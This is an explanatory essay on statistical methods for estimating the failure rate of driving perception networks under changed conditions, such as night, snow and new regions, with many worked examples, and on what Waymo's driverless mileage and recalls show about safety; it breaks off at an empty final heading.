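Larger or more accurate networks often lose less performance on new data. In the experiments of Recht and colleagues, networks with higher original accuracy generally lost less, and each point of improvement on the old CIFAR-10 test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one. Mahin and colleagues found a smaller effect between two versions of the same detector. At night the medium-sized version lost 53% of its score and the small one 58%, while in snow they lost the same percentage. Across different designs, size did not reliably predict which detector would lose least. Faster R-CNN, an older type of detector, kept the largest share of its clear-weather score, although the more accurate YOLO11m still had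 the highest average score in bad conditions.

Pretraining on large general image collections seems to matter more. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, trained driving networks in a simulator on dry summer days on country roads, then changed up to three conditions at once. A run counted as a success if the car completed 200 simulator steps, a little under seven seconds. After three changes, networks that used image features from a frozen pretrained model succeeded in more than 85% of runs, while those without such features fell below 50%. A similar network without pretrained features took 17 milliseconds per image, but computing those features took from about 40 milliseconds to more than two seconds, and two seconds is too slow for driving.

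The same study shows why one can't test each condition separately and add up the losses. Averaged over the networks, the loss was 31% from day to night and also 31% from country to city, but only 29% when both changed together, possibly because street lighting helps. When day changed to night and spring to summer at once, the loss was 81%.

Other studies also suggest that pretraining helps. *The Constant Eye* (2026) found driving models fragile when only the appearance of a scene changed, and proposes using a frozen pretrained model as a remedy. In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested networks on ten sign collections. For each test, they excluded the whole collection from training and, if it came from a specific region, all other images from that region. CLIP, a model pretrained on images with their captions, transferred well. This design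 is a good model for the stop-sign test because it measures performance in a region the network was not trained on. However, it can't fully rule out that the web images used to pretrain a model included signs from that region.

Even a small loss of accuracy can push a network past a fixed safety limit. The best CIFAR-10 network lost only 2.9 points of accuracy on the remade test, from 98.4% to 95.5%, but its error rate rose from 1.6% to 4.5%, a factor of 2.8. If the stop-sign network's miss rate rose by the same factor on the road, it would have to be about 0.07% or lower in the test to stay within the 0.2% limit. Showing that at 95% confidence takes about 4,200 test images without a miss, and applying the factor of 2.8 to stop signs would itself be a guess.

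## Can the error rate under new conditions be estimated without labels?

A developer may have labelled test images from one population, P, and a large number of unlabelled images from the road, Q. The developer can use the road images to measure how often it is dark and how confident the network is, but not how often the network is wrong. Several methods exist for estimating the failure rate R(Q) anyway, but each needs an assumption about how P and Q differ, and the developer often can't check that assumption without road labels.

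### Giving night images more weight

If the car drives at night more often than the test set suggests, the tester can count each night image more heavily. Importance weighting does this with the ratio w(x) = Q(x)/P(x), which is above 1 for inputs that are more common on the road than in the test. Since Q(x) = P(x) · w(x),

R(Q) = Σ Q(x) · F(x) = Σ P(x) · w(x) · F(x).

The last sum is an average over the test population, so the tester can estimate it from the n test images as (1/n) Σ w(x_i) · F(x_i). This works under two conditions. The correct answer for a given input must be the same on the road as in the test, and every input that occurs on the road must have had some chance of appearing in the test. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) states these conditions for covariate shift.

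In the example of the network that misses 0.1% of signs by day and 2% at night, night images make up 5% of the test set and 30% of images on the road. Each day image therefore gets a weight of 0.70/0.95 = 0.74, and each night image gets 0.30/0.05 = 6. In 1,000 test images, the tester should expect about one miss by day and one at night. The unweighted miss rate is then 0.2%, while the weighted rate is (0.74 + 6)/1,000 = 0.67%, which is the true rate on the road.

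The estimate is right on average but imprecise. If the network happens to miss no night image, which has a probability of 36%, the result is about 0.07%, and with two night misses it is 1.27%. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, quote a popular rule of thumb for the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ w(x_i))² / Σ w(x_i)².

With 950 day images and 50 night images, this gives an effective sample size of 432. But the rule ignores where the failures occur. Here most occur at night, where the weights are large, so the weighted estimate is only about as precise as one from 180 randomly chosen road images. Even if the network gets all 1,000 test images right, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate on the road is 1.7%, compared with 0.3% for 1,000 images drawn from the road, because only the 50 night images provide evidence about the miss rate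 at night.

These weights also assume that night images in the test look like night images on the road. If the cameras have aged since the test images were taken, the estimate can be wrong even when the shares of day and night are right. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that most research on such estimates makes strong assumptions about where the change comes from. The paper tries to handle a changed population and degraded data together.

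A developer can avoid categories by training a classifier to tell test images from road images and converting its output into a ratio that weights each test image. But camera images contain so much detail that the classifier may separate the two sets almost perfectly, using the camera model or the season. If it does, the weights become extreme, and a few test images determine the estimated error rate.

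In *Safety Performance of Neural Networks in the Presence of Covariate Shift*, Cheng, Ruess and Theodorou (2023) propose comparing neuron responses inside the network instead. The car records histograms of how strongly selected neurons respond during driving, so it doesn't need to store or send any images. An optimisation program then removes as few test images as possible to make the rest produce similar histograms, and the tester recalculates the failure rate on those that remain. In the day-night example, a perfect version would keep all 50 night images and 117 of the day images. Even with the other day images discarded, the estimate would be almost as precise as with weights, because the day images already contributed little.

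Cheng and colleagues tried the method on handwritten digits. They gave the test set too many sevens, eights and nines, then reduced it to match the histograms of 20 neurons to those from 5,300 "operational" images with fewer of these digits. In most runs, the mix of digits in the reduced test set moved closer to the operational mix. They did not report whether the estimated error rate also became more accurate, the result a safety argument would need.

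### When the test contains no snow

Suppose 2% of the stop signs that the car passes are covered in snow and the test set contains none. For those images P(x) is zero, so the weight is undefined. The software gives no warning, because it calculates weights only for test images, and none of them shows snow. If the network misses 0.1% of the other signs and a share s of the snow-covered ones, then

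R(Q) = 0.98 · 0.1% + 0.02 · s.

The true error rate lies between 0.1% and 2.1%, depending on s, the fraction of snow-covered signs the network misses, but the weighted estimate is about 0.1% whatever the value of s. The network meets the 0.2% target only if it misses at most 5.1% of the snow-covered signs. Unlabelled road images can at least show that snow is present, if someone checks for it.

Prediction intervals have the same problem. Ordinary split conformal prediction, which sets the width of its intervals from the errors on calibration samples, loses its guarantee when the mix of inputs changes. The distance intervals in the earlier example have 92% coverage by day and 52% at night. If the share of night images rises from 5% to 30%, overall coverage falls from 90% to 80%.

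Tibshirani and colleagues restore the 90% by weighting the calibration errors. For a new image x, calibration error i gets the weight

w(x_i) / (Σ w(x_j) + w(x)),

and the remaining weight, w(x)/(Σ w(x_j) + w(x)), goes to an imaginary error of infinite size. The width of the interval is the smallest error at which the accumulated weight reaches 90%. In 5,000 random splits of a data set on the noise of aircraft wings, ordinary intervals covered 82.2% of the shifted samples on average and weighted ones 90.8%. Individual results varied more with the weights, because the effective sample size was smaller. The weights in this comparison were the true ones, which a car developer would have to estimate.

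When label frequencies shift, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* builds the weights the same way, from the ratio of each correct answer's frequency under the new conditions to its frequency under the old ones.

With 1,000 calibration samples, the interval becomes infinitely wide if the new kind of image is more than about 111 times as common on the road as in the calibration set. This warning is useful, but it depends on giving the new image the right weight. *KMM-CP* (2026) restates the condition that the calibration population must include every kind of input met in use, so the guarantee does not cover snow.

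Like the ordinary guarantee, the weighted one holds on average over calibration sets. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) studies what holds for a single set. In one of its examples, a small group of inputs is 21 times as common in use as in calibration, while the frequency of other inputs hardly changes. The rule of thumb above would reduce the effective sample size by less than a quarter, whereas a bound that scales with the largest weight reduces it by a factor of 21.

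### Bounds instead of estimates

A developer who can't estimate R(Q) might settle for an upper limit. The best-known one comes from Ben-David and colleagues, who published it in 2010 for networks that answer yes or no. It considers all the networks that a developer could have trained with a given design:

R(Q) ≤ R(P) + D + λ.

D is the largest difference, over all pairs of these networks, between a pair's disagreement rate on P and its disagreement rate on Q. λ is the smallest sum of test and road failure rates that any one of the networks achieves. To see why the bound holds, let h be the developer's network and h* the network that achieves λ.

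1. On the road, h fails at most as often as h* fails plus as often as the two disagree.
2. Their disagreement rate on the road is at most D higher than in the test.
3. In the test, they disagree at most as often as h fails plus as often as h* fails.

Adding these up gives R(P) + D plus the two failure rates of h*, which are λ.

D is never larger than the total variation distance, and a developer can in principle estimate it from unlabelled images. But λ includes a failure rate on the road, so calculating it requires the missing labels. People usually assume that a large network is flexible enough to learn both populations, which would make λ small. But the same flexibility makes D large, because two very flexible networks can agree on nearly every test image and disagree on nearly every road image. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, add that bounds of this type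 become looser as the shift grows and miss the trends observed in practice.

Another approach is to calculate the worst failure rate over a whole set of nearby populations. If no kind of input is more than B times as common on the road as in the test, then w(x) ≤ B everywhere and

R(Q) ≤ B · R(P).

For rare failures, this bound is much tighter than the one that adds the total variation distance. In the day-night example B is 6, so a test result of 0.195% limits the miss rate on the road to 1.2%, whereas adding the distance of 0.25 gave a limit of about 25%. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 0.2% for every population with B = 6, the network's miss rate in the test must be at most 0.033%. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about 9,000 images without a failure. This seems the most practical of the bounds for a safety argument, provided that the developer can defend the value of B, which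 becomes infinite if the test set lacks even one condition that occurs on the road, such as snow.

### Using the network's own confidence

Machine-learning researchers have mostly looked for estimates that work well in experiments, with or without a guarantee. The simplest uses the network's average confidence, so an average of 97% gives an estimated error rate of 3%. This estimate is usually too low because networks are often overconfident.

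Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues introduced, corrects for this with the labelled test set:

1. Measure the error rate on the test set, say 20 errors in 1,000 images.
2. Choose the confidence threshold below which exactly 20 of the test images fall. These need not be the 20 wrong ones.
3. Count the road images below the same threshold. If there are 470 in 10,000, the estimated error rate on the road is 4.7%.

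Across several image and text collections, Garg and colleagues found that ATC's estimates were off by 0.4 to 5.8 percentage points on average, with errors two to four times smaller than those of earlier methods. The estimates were much worse when the new images showed subtypes of a class that the network had not seen in training, with even the best version of ATC off by about 7 to 18 points. A car's network would face this kind of change if it encountered electric scooters and had been trained without them.

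ATC is also poorly suited to rare failures. If the stop-sign network misses 2 signs in 1,000, the threshold lies between the second and third lowest confidence values, so the estimate for the whole fleet depends on two or three images.

### Comparing networks with one another

If one plots the accuracy of many networks on an old test set against their accuracy on new data, the points often lie close to a straight line. A developer who knew the line could use it to estimate any network's accuracy on the new data from its accuracy on the old test set. But fitting the line requires labels from the new conditions, as *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) points out.

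Baek and colleagues found a way around this. They measured how often two networks give the same answer, which requires no labels, and plotted this agreement on old data against agreement on new data. Where accuracy followed a line, agreement did too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. The simplest version of their method has three steps:

1. Collect several networks trained on the same data and calculate the agreement of each pair, once on the test images and once on the road images.
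2. Transform all the rates with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, and fit a line with slope a and intercept b.
3. Insert the network's measured test accuracy into Φ⁻¹(road accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(test accuracy) + b.

A second version also uses how often each network agrees with the others on the new data. Its estimates were off by an average of 0.3 to 3.9 percentage points on eight data sets where the linear relationship held. They were off by about 5 points on images of cancer tissue and photos from wildlife cameras, where the relationship did not hold. ATC was off by about 12 points on both.

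The small remaining gap between the agreement line and the accuracy line matters for a very accurate network. For one of the remade image collections, Baek and colleagues report an agreement line with slope 0.857 and intercept −0.205, and an accuracy line with slope 0.842 and intercept −0.216. For a network that is 99.8% accurate on the old test, the agreement line predicts an error rate of 1.2% on the remade collection and the accuracy line predicts 1.4%. The difference is almost as large as the 0.2% error rate allowed for the stop-sign network.

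Usefully, this method lets the developer check from unlabelled data whether agreement follows a line, but nobody has proved that accuracy must then follow the same line. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) reports spurious predictions of this kind for tabular data converted into text embeddings. Networks trained on the same images may also make the same mistakes. If they all overlook snow-covered signs, they will agree perfectly on those signs despite being wrong.

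### Newer tests, including on driving data

Most early experiments used photo collections with one label per image. Wu, Slieter and colleagues (2025) tested the estimators on lane detection in *LanePerf*, a study from Volkswagen's software company CARIAD and two German research institutes. They trained a detector in one condition, such as residential streets, and estimated its F1 score in others. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the detector misses lanes or reports lanes that don't exist.

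| Estimator | Average error in the F1 score |
|---|---|
| ATC | 0.183 |
| Average confidence | 0.130 |
| LanePerf, the study's own method | 0.117 |

ATC did worse than the plain average it was meant to improve on. Wu and colleagues suggest that tuning on data from the original condition overfits the estimator to that condition. Their own method adds features from a general pretrained image model. For parking lots, its average error was still 0.19, compared with a real drop of 0.23 in the detector's score, from 0.60 to 0.37. These errors are for single video segments of about 200 frames, so an average over many segments might be more accurate.

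When a lane detector reports no lane, there is no confidence value to average, and the road may have no lane or the detector may have missed one. Estimates based on average confidence have the same weakness for stop signs, because a detector that misses a sign gives no confidence value for it.

*Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (Yoo, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) estimates a detector's accuracy from the candidate boxes that the detector produces before it discards overlapping ones. The method measures how well the discarded boxes match the remaining ones and learns how this match relates to accuracy from other labelled data sets with artificial noise, fog and snow added. For vehicle detectors, the estimated mAP score was typically off by about 5 points (the paper gives both 4.61 and 5.03), compared with about 9 for ATC. That is a clear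 improvement, but the mAP scores themselves ranged only from near 0 to 40, and the errors grew with the severity of the disturbance.

Rare classes are a further difficulty. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) tested estimators on medical images and small photos. ATC was off by 4.4 percentage points on average, and using a separate threshold for each class reduced this to 3.5. When the new data contained only the two rarest classes, the ordinary methods were off by 27 points on average, and class-specific tuning reduced this only to about 22.

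Other work from 2026 has not removed the basic weakness. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) shows that confidence-based estimators underestimate the error rate of radar detectors. It proposes comparing the detector's outputs with the class proportions in the training data, but notes that this can miss errors that leave the proportions unchanged. For example, if a network mistook every stop sign for a yield sign and vice versa, and both were equally common, the proportions would stay the same. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) attributes the weakness to relying on the tested network's own outputs, and adds a large pretrained model to check them against. This helped on many data sets, but it can't reveal errors that both models share.

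### Two worlds with the same data

No estimator can solve this problem in general without labels from the new conditions. Suppose a developer has a labelled test set without snow and 10,000 unlabelled road images of junctions. Of these images, 200 show a snow-covered sign, and the network answers "no stop sign" for each. If none of the signs is a stop sign, the network is right about all 200. If they all are, its error rate is 2 percentage points higher, but the developer's data are the same.

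The labelled images, the road images and the network's outputs are identical in both worlds. An estimator that uses only these must return the same number in both, so it is wrong by at least 1 percentage point in one of them, even with ten million unlabelled images.

Garg and colleagues prove that when the network can be any classifier, its accuracy on the road can be determined only if the assumptions and the available data leave just one possibility for how the correct answers depend on the input. Estimating the error rate is then as hard as finding the best classifier for the road.

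Even with familiar kinds of input, unlabeled data can be consistent with more than one error rate. Suppose 500 of 1,000 test images contain a stop sign, and the network reports a sign in 450 of these and in 100 of the others. It misses 50 signs and makes 100 false reports, an error rate of 15%. On the road it reports a sign in 27% of images. If signs have become rarer but look the same as before, they now appear in 10% of images, and the network is wrong on 19%. If instead each answer, "sign" or "no sign", is as likely to be correct as it was in the test, the network is wrong on 13%. Garg and colleagues use a similar example to show that no single method can be right under both covariate shift and label-frequency shift.

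Every method therefore adds an assumption that rules out one of the worlds:

| Method | Added assumption | Can the developer check it without road labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting, weighted conformal prediction, reshaped test set | Correct answers stay the same, and the test includes every kind of road input | Only the second part, and only for differences that someone looks for |
| Ben-David bound | One network could do well on both populations | No |
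| Worst-case bound with factor B | Correct answers stay the same, and no kind of input is more than B times as common on the road | Only the factor, for known categories |
| ATC | The threshold from the test also fits the road | No |
| Agreement line | Accuracy follows the same line as agreement | Only whether agreement follows a line |
| Relationship learned from other labelled data | The relationship also holds on the new road | No |
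| Second model as reference | The two models make different errors | No |

A stop sign remains a stop sign at night, so importance weighting's assumption is reasonable when the share of night driving changes. ATC's assumption is harder to defend in a safety argument because it concerns how the network behaves on images that nobody has checked. Such estimates seem more useful as a warning, for example to help decide which city's images to label first.

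### What a few road labels add

A small labelled sample from the road can distinguish the two worlds. If the developer labels 149 of the 10,000 junction images at random, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the 200 snow-covered signs is among them. Picking out the snow images first and labelling a random selection of those takes even less work. If the network is right on all 59 images in that selection, it fails on at most 5% of snow-covered signs at 95% confidence. In the earlier example it could miss 5.1% of such signs and still meet the 0.2% target, so this result would be enough to show that it meets the target, if the developer already knows the miss rate on the other signs.

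In the day-night example, most of the uncertainty comes from the 50 night images. Labelling 300 more night images from the road would reduce the standard error of the estimated miss rate from 0.60 to 0.24 percentage points.

Labelled road images can also test a label-free estimate. If ATC predicts an error rate of 0.5% and the network fails on six of 300 randomly chosen road images, the prediction is almost certainly too low, since six or more failures would occur less than 1% of the time at that rate. Li and colleagues recommend using a small labelled sample to check their estimates and recalibrate them if necessary. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a limited number of new labels to learn where the old network is still right, which can take less data than training a new one. In one of its examples, the labels change but the inputs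 stay the same, so unlabelled data would not reveal the shift.

A few hundred labels are enough to reveal a high error rate but not to show that the failure rate is very low. Showing a rate of at most 0.2% takes 1,497 randomly sampled road images with no failures. That result holds whatever the shift was, but only for the population the developer sampled.

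## How much driving would show that failures are rare enough?

A labelled sample from the road can show that the stop-sign network misses at most 0.2% of signs in single images. Whether 0.2% is low enough depends on how often such misses hurt people, so the acceptable miss rate has to come from a target for the whole vehicle. The European Union's 2022 rules for approving automated driving systems mention an indicative target of one death per ten million hours of operation (10⁻⁷ per hour). Manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it.

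### From a crash target to a miss rate

The EU figure covers everything that can go wrong with the car. Suppose a manufacturer reserves 1% of it for overlooked stop signs, which leaves 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour. An overlooked sign kills someone only if several things coincide:

deaths per hour = r · p · s · c.

Here r is the number of stop signs the car meets per hour, and p is the probability that the network misses a sign in the first image where the car needs to detect it. The factor s is the probability that such a miss lasts until the car can no longer stop, and c is the probability that driving past the sign kills someone.

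Suppose r = 10 and c = 1 in 10,000. The value of c is invented, and assumes that crossing traffic is close enough to collide at one junction in 20, that nobody manages to brake or swerve in one of every 10 such cases, and that one collision in 50 is fatal. The car can then overlook at most one sign in a million and still meet the target, so p · s ≤ 10⁻⁶. If p is 0.2%, at most one miss in 2,000 may last for the whole approach.

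A network with independent errors would meet this requirement easily, but a network that misses a dirty or half-hidden sign in one image tends to miss it in the next images too. If s is close to 1, a miss rate of 0.2% is almost 2,000 times too high.

To show at 95% confidence that s is at most 1 in 2,000, the developer needs to observe 5,990 misses, all of them brief. A network that misses 0.2% of signs produces that many in about 3 million approaches. Testing p · s directly also takes about 3 million approaches, so splitting it into two factors does not reduce the driving needed unless the developer can provoke misses instead of waiting for them.

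The factor c reduces the amount of driving needed, because the developer can take it from traffic statistics. Showing 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour directly would take 3 billion hours without a death, but with c, 3 million approaches are enough, or 300,000 hours at ten signs an hour. However, c has to be right for the junctions where the network actually overlooks signs. If parked lorries hide signs mostly at busy junctions, the average c over all junctions is too low.

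Oboril and colleagues do a similar calculation for German motorways. In 2019, official statistics recorded 19,980 accidents with severe or fatal injuries over 252.8 billion kilometres, or one per 130,000 hours at 100 km/h. They suggest that an automated car should be 10 to 100 times better than a human driver. If the target is one severe collision per million hours, and about a fifth of severe misses lead to a collision, the perception system can have at most one severe miss per 200,000 hours. Their research detector produced about two per hour, more than 400,000 times the limit.

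The calculation assumes that errors and dangerous situations occur independently. This may not hold in heavy spray, which hides the vehicle ahead and also makes that vehicle more likely to brake. The one-fifth figure also comes from only 150 hours of drone recordings of traffic, which were not enough to determine how fast people drive on German motorways.

### Driving until nothing happens

Someone who distrusts all these factors can test the vehicle as a whole. The zero-failure formula applies to hours and miles as well as images, so the car has to drive, without a failure, about three times the average interval that the target allows between failures.

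| Target | Failure-free hours at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| One severe accident per 130,000 hours (human drivers, German motorways) | 390,000 |
| One severe accident per million hours | 3 million |
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles (US roads, at an assumed 25 mph) | 11 million |
| 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour (EU indicative target) | 30 million |
| 10⁻⁹ failures per hour (flight-critical systems) | 3 billion |

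Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation, that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that of US human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Any deaths would increase the miles needed. Measuring a death rate similar to that of human drivers to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show the same for injuries.

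Computer scientists had run into the same obstacle long before. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered the failure rates demanded of aircraft controls. Three billion hours of testing would take 342,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli also examined models that extrapolate from the rate at which testers find and remove faults, and concluded that these also require too much testing.

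Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that if you have no strong opinion about a system beforehand and it runs for t hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is only about one half. This follows from giving all failure rates λ equal weight before the test. After t failure-free hours, the weight of λ is proportional to e^(−λt). Averaging e^(−λu), the probability of surviving another u hours, over these weights gives t/(t + u), which is ½ when u = t. To be 99% sure that the system will survive the next 1,000 hours, you therefore need 99,000 failure-free hours.

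Large fleets have put this distance within reach. At RAND's rate of use, the 4,488 robotaxis that Alphabet's Waymo operated in November 2026 would cover 275 million miles in 102 days, though real robotaxis would take longer because they also have to charge, wait and park. But a company collects most of these miles only after it has put the cars on public roads, so they can't serve as the evidence for putting them there.

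### Counting what engineers already know

RAND's calculation leaves out what engineers know before the first mile, such as component test results. A Bayesian calculation can include this knowledge, but it normally needs a complete prior, and as the example of a perfect score on 1,000 images showed, the result can depend heavily on a prior that nobody can defend in detail. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed in 2011, requires the assessor to specify much less. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied it to self-driving cars.

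The assessor states one belief, that the car's death rate is no higher than ε, with confidence θ (for example, 90%). Many priors fit this belief, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable answer. Suppose the car has driven n miles without a death, and the claim is that its death rate is at most b, which is higher than ε.

1. A car with death rate p drives n miles without a death with probability (1 − p)^n, so a perfect record favours low rates.
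2. The prior must put probability θ somewhere between 0 and ε. The record supports these rates least if they all lie at ε.
3. The remaining 1 − θ hurts the claim most if it lies just above b, where the claim is false but a perfect record is still as likely as possible.
4. By Bayes' rule, the confidence in the claim is therefore at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n].

Let b be the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ε a tenth of it.

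| Confidence beforehand that the car is ten times safer than required | Miles without a death for 95% confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | none |

An assessor who starts out 90% confident needs little more than a quarter of RAND's distance, while a sceptic needs more. The last row shows the method's weakness. Someone who is already 95% sure that the car is ten times better than required can claim it is good enough without any driving. The method avoids an arbitrary choice of shape for the prior, but the assessor must still justify θ with evidence about this car in these conditions. That evidence seems hard to supply at the 90% level for a network whose developers can't say what its parameters mean.

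A single death also reduces the confidence to zero, because the least favourable prior then puts the probability θ on a death rate of exactly zero, which the death has disproved. To avoid this, the assessor must also state a lower limit on the death rate, one that no car could beat because other people cause some crashes.

### Splitting the proof between sensors

Another way to reduce the driving is to give the car several perception systems, any one of which can make it brake, and test each separately. To calculate the savings, Gottschalk and colleagues assume that human drivers have one fatal accident per 250 million kilometres, require the car to have a tenth as many, and allow perception errors to cause half of those. A direct test would then take 15 billion kilometres. Labelling one image every ten metres would mean 1.5 trillion images and cost at least €1.16 trillion, about a third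 of Germany's economic output in 2019.

With two independent systems, the car fails only if both fail at once, so the probabilities multiply. To reach one failure in 5 billion kilometres together, each system may fail once in about 71,000. If ρ is the correlation between their errors and both have the same small failure rate p, the general formula is

joint failure rate ≈ ρ · p + p².

Since p is tiny, even a small ρ makes the first term dominate.

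| Perception systems | Labelled images needed |
|---|---|
| One | 1.5 trillion |
| Two, independent | 52 million |
| Two, correlation 0.01 | 37 billion |
| Three, independent | 1.5 million |
| Three, correlation 0.01 | 5 billion |

Gottschalk and colleagues measured the correlation between the errors of small image classifiers. For pairs trained on the same handwritten letters it was 0.71, and training them on separate data lowered it only to 0.58. For small colour photographs it was 0.73 with the same training data and about 0.65 with separate data. Changing the networks' design or starting parameters made almost no difference. On the images where the networks were most confident, their errors coincided almost completely, so a second network helps least against confident errors.

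Penalising shared errors during training reduced the correlation between the networks' errors, but strong penalties made the individual networks less accurate. Giving the networks different inputs worked better. When each of five networks was given a different view of a three-dimensional digit, the average correlation was about 0.25, and at least one network was right 97% of the time. If the errors had been independent, this figure would have been almost 100%.

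If two stop-sign networks each miss 0.2% of signs and their misses have a correlation of 0.25, both miss the same sign 0.05% of the time. With a correlation of 0.6, the joint miss rate is 0.12%, and if the networks were independent, it would be 0.0004%. A second network therefore makes the car safer, but the joint miss rate remains far above what independence would give. If either network can stop the car, it will also stop for the false alarms of both.

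These were toy problems. A camera, a radar and a laser scanner differ more than two views of a digit do, so their errors may well be less correlated. But the developer would have to prove it, and Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that showing a sufficiently low correlation takes roughly as much data as the direct test. Butler and Finelli made the same objection to running separately written programs side by side, arguing that no experiment of practical length can confirm independence at such low failure rates. Redundancy is a good reason to expect fewer crashes, but developers still need evidence of how often the sensors fail together.

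### What 270 million driverless miles show

Waymo reports more than 270 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It also says that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure quoted by Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. A test set could not have provided this evidence, because the driving involved every part of the car and every situation the fleet encountered.

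How much the 95% means depends on the human benchmark. Waymo's researchers build it from police-reported crashes in the areas where the company operates. They adjust for unreported crashes and for robotaxis spending more of their time on busy city streets. They count every crash involving a Waymo car, whoever caused it. Manufacturers must report such crashes to the US regulator, so outsiders can check most of the crash count, but the mileage comes from the company.

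The benchmark includes drunk and exhausted drivers and people in old cars without automatic emergency braking, so it is the right comparison for judging whether robotaxis reduce harm on today's roads. A sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat, and the published percentage doesn't show how Waymo would compare with one.

A small number of serious-injury crashes can still show a large improvement over human drivers. Suppose Waymo had 3 such crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 60 (an invented number). The 95% interval for a count of 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction is between 85% and 99%. Even an 85% reduction is large, and a moderate error in the human benchmark would not erase it.

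The miles are much weaker evidence about deaths. At the national rate for human drivers, about three deaths would be expected in 270 million miles. If Waymo had no deaths over that distance, the upper limit on its rate at 95% confidence would be 1.11 per 100 million miles, just above the human rate of 1.09. But Waymo cars have been in fatal crashes. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit vehicles waiting at a junction, including an empty Waymo. The benchmark includes crashes regardless of blame, so this one counts, and one death raises the limit to 1.76. To show a 95% reduction in deaths, the fleet would need to drive 5.5 billion miles without one. The national rate is only a rough standard because it includes country roads and motorways, where robotaxis have driven little.

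The 270 million miles also mix many versions of the software, and results from an old version don't automatically apply to a new one, just as they don't for a retrained network. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that drove past stopped school buses. This behaviour appeared only with a release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do, so the millions of earlier miles contained no information about it. New cities and new kinds of road raise the same difficulty, because the average then describes a population P that differs from the driving the fleet is moving into.

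### Closed lanes and hand signals

While the average was improving, Waymo recalled its cars several times because of failures in particular situations. Such recalls usually mean a software update or a restriction on where the cars may drive, and the cars stay in service.

| Recall | Situation | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Stopped school buses | 3,067 |
| May 2026 | Flooded roads | 3,791 |
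| June 2026 | Freeway construction zones | 3,871 |
| November 2026 | Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 |
| November 2026 | Police directing traffic by hand | 4,488 |

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes how the freeway problem developed. One car on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced countermeasures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began updating the software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June.

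More closed-lane incidents followed. According to Rivers, the November filing lists eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, all without collisions or injuries. In another incident, a Waymo tried to overtake police cars that were slowing all lanes of a freeway, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California banned Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company stopped freeway trips nationwide.

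Not all of these failures can be attributed to a perception network. In its filing on the May events, Waymo blames a system that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. Waymo does not specify in the filing which component failed to recognise it, or whether the zones differed from the training data. In the school-bus cases, the cars had already stopped or were stopping, but drove on because the system determined that it was in the bus's way. Even a perfect score on a test of school-bus images would not have revealed this fault.

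Cars in a fleet are more likely to share a fault than the same number of human drivers. Seven of the 13 freeway events in the June filing happened on one day and five on another. All the cars run much the same software, so if one misjudges a closed lane, the next to arrive may well do the same. Seven such events therefore provide less information than seven independent ones, as with frames from one drive. A shared fault can also spread quickly, although Waymo took only 12 days to install the school-bus fix in every affected car.

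### How an average hides a bad situation

None of this contradicts the 95%, because the overall rate weights each situation by how often it occurs, and a rare situation gets very little weight. Suppose a robotaxi meets a closed freeway lane once in 100,000 miles, enters it one time in ten, and seriously injures someone in one entry out of 500 (all three figures are invented). In 270 million miles, the fleet would meet 2,700 closed lanes and drive into 270 of them, causing about half a serious crash on average. If the fleet otherwise had 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had 60, that extra half crash would reduce its advantage from 95% to 94%.

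A passenger's risk is close to the average, but a road crew's is higher because the workers meet robotaxis only in the situation where one in ten goes wrong. A police officer directing traffic by hand is in the same position. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, describes the cars as adept in normal conditions but prone to trouble when something unexpected happens.

The absence of injuries is weak evidence that such entries are harmless. If we treat the incidents as independent, eleven without a collision show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 24% of such incidents lead to one. A safety claim for a particular situation therefore needs its own count of encounters and failures. Crash statistics can't replace that count, because most failures in a rare situation don't cause a crash and so aren't recorded there.

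### Did the school-bus fix work?

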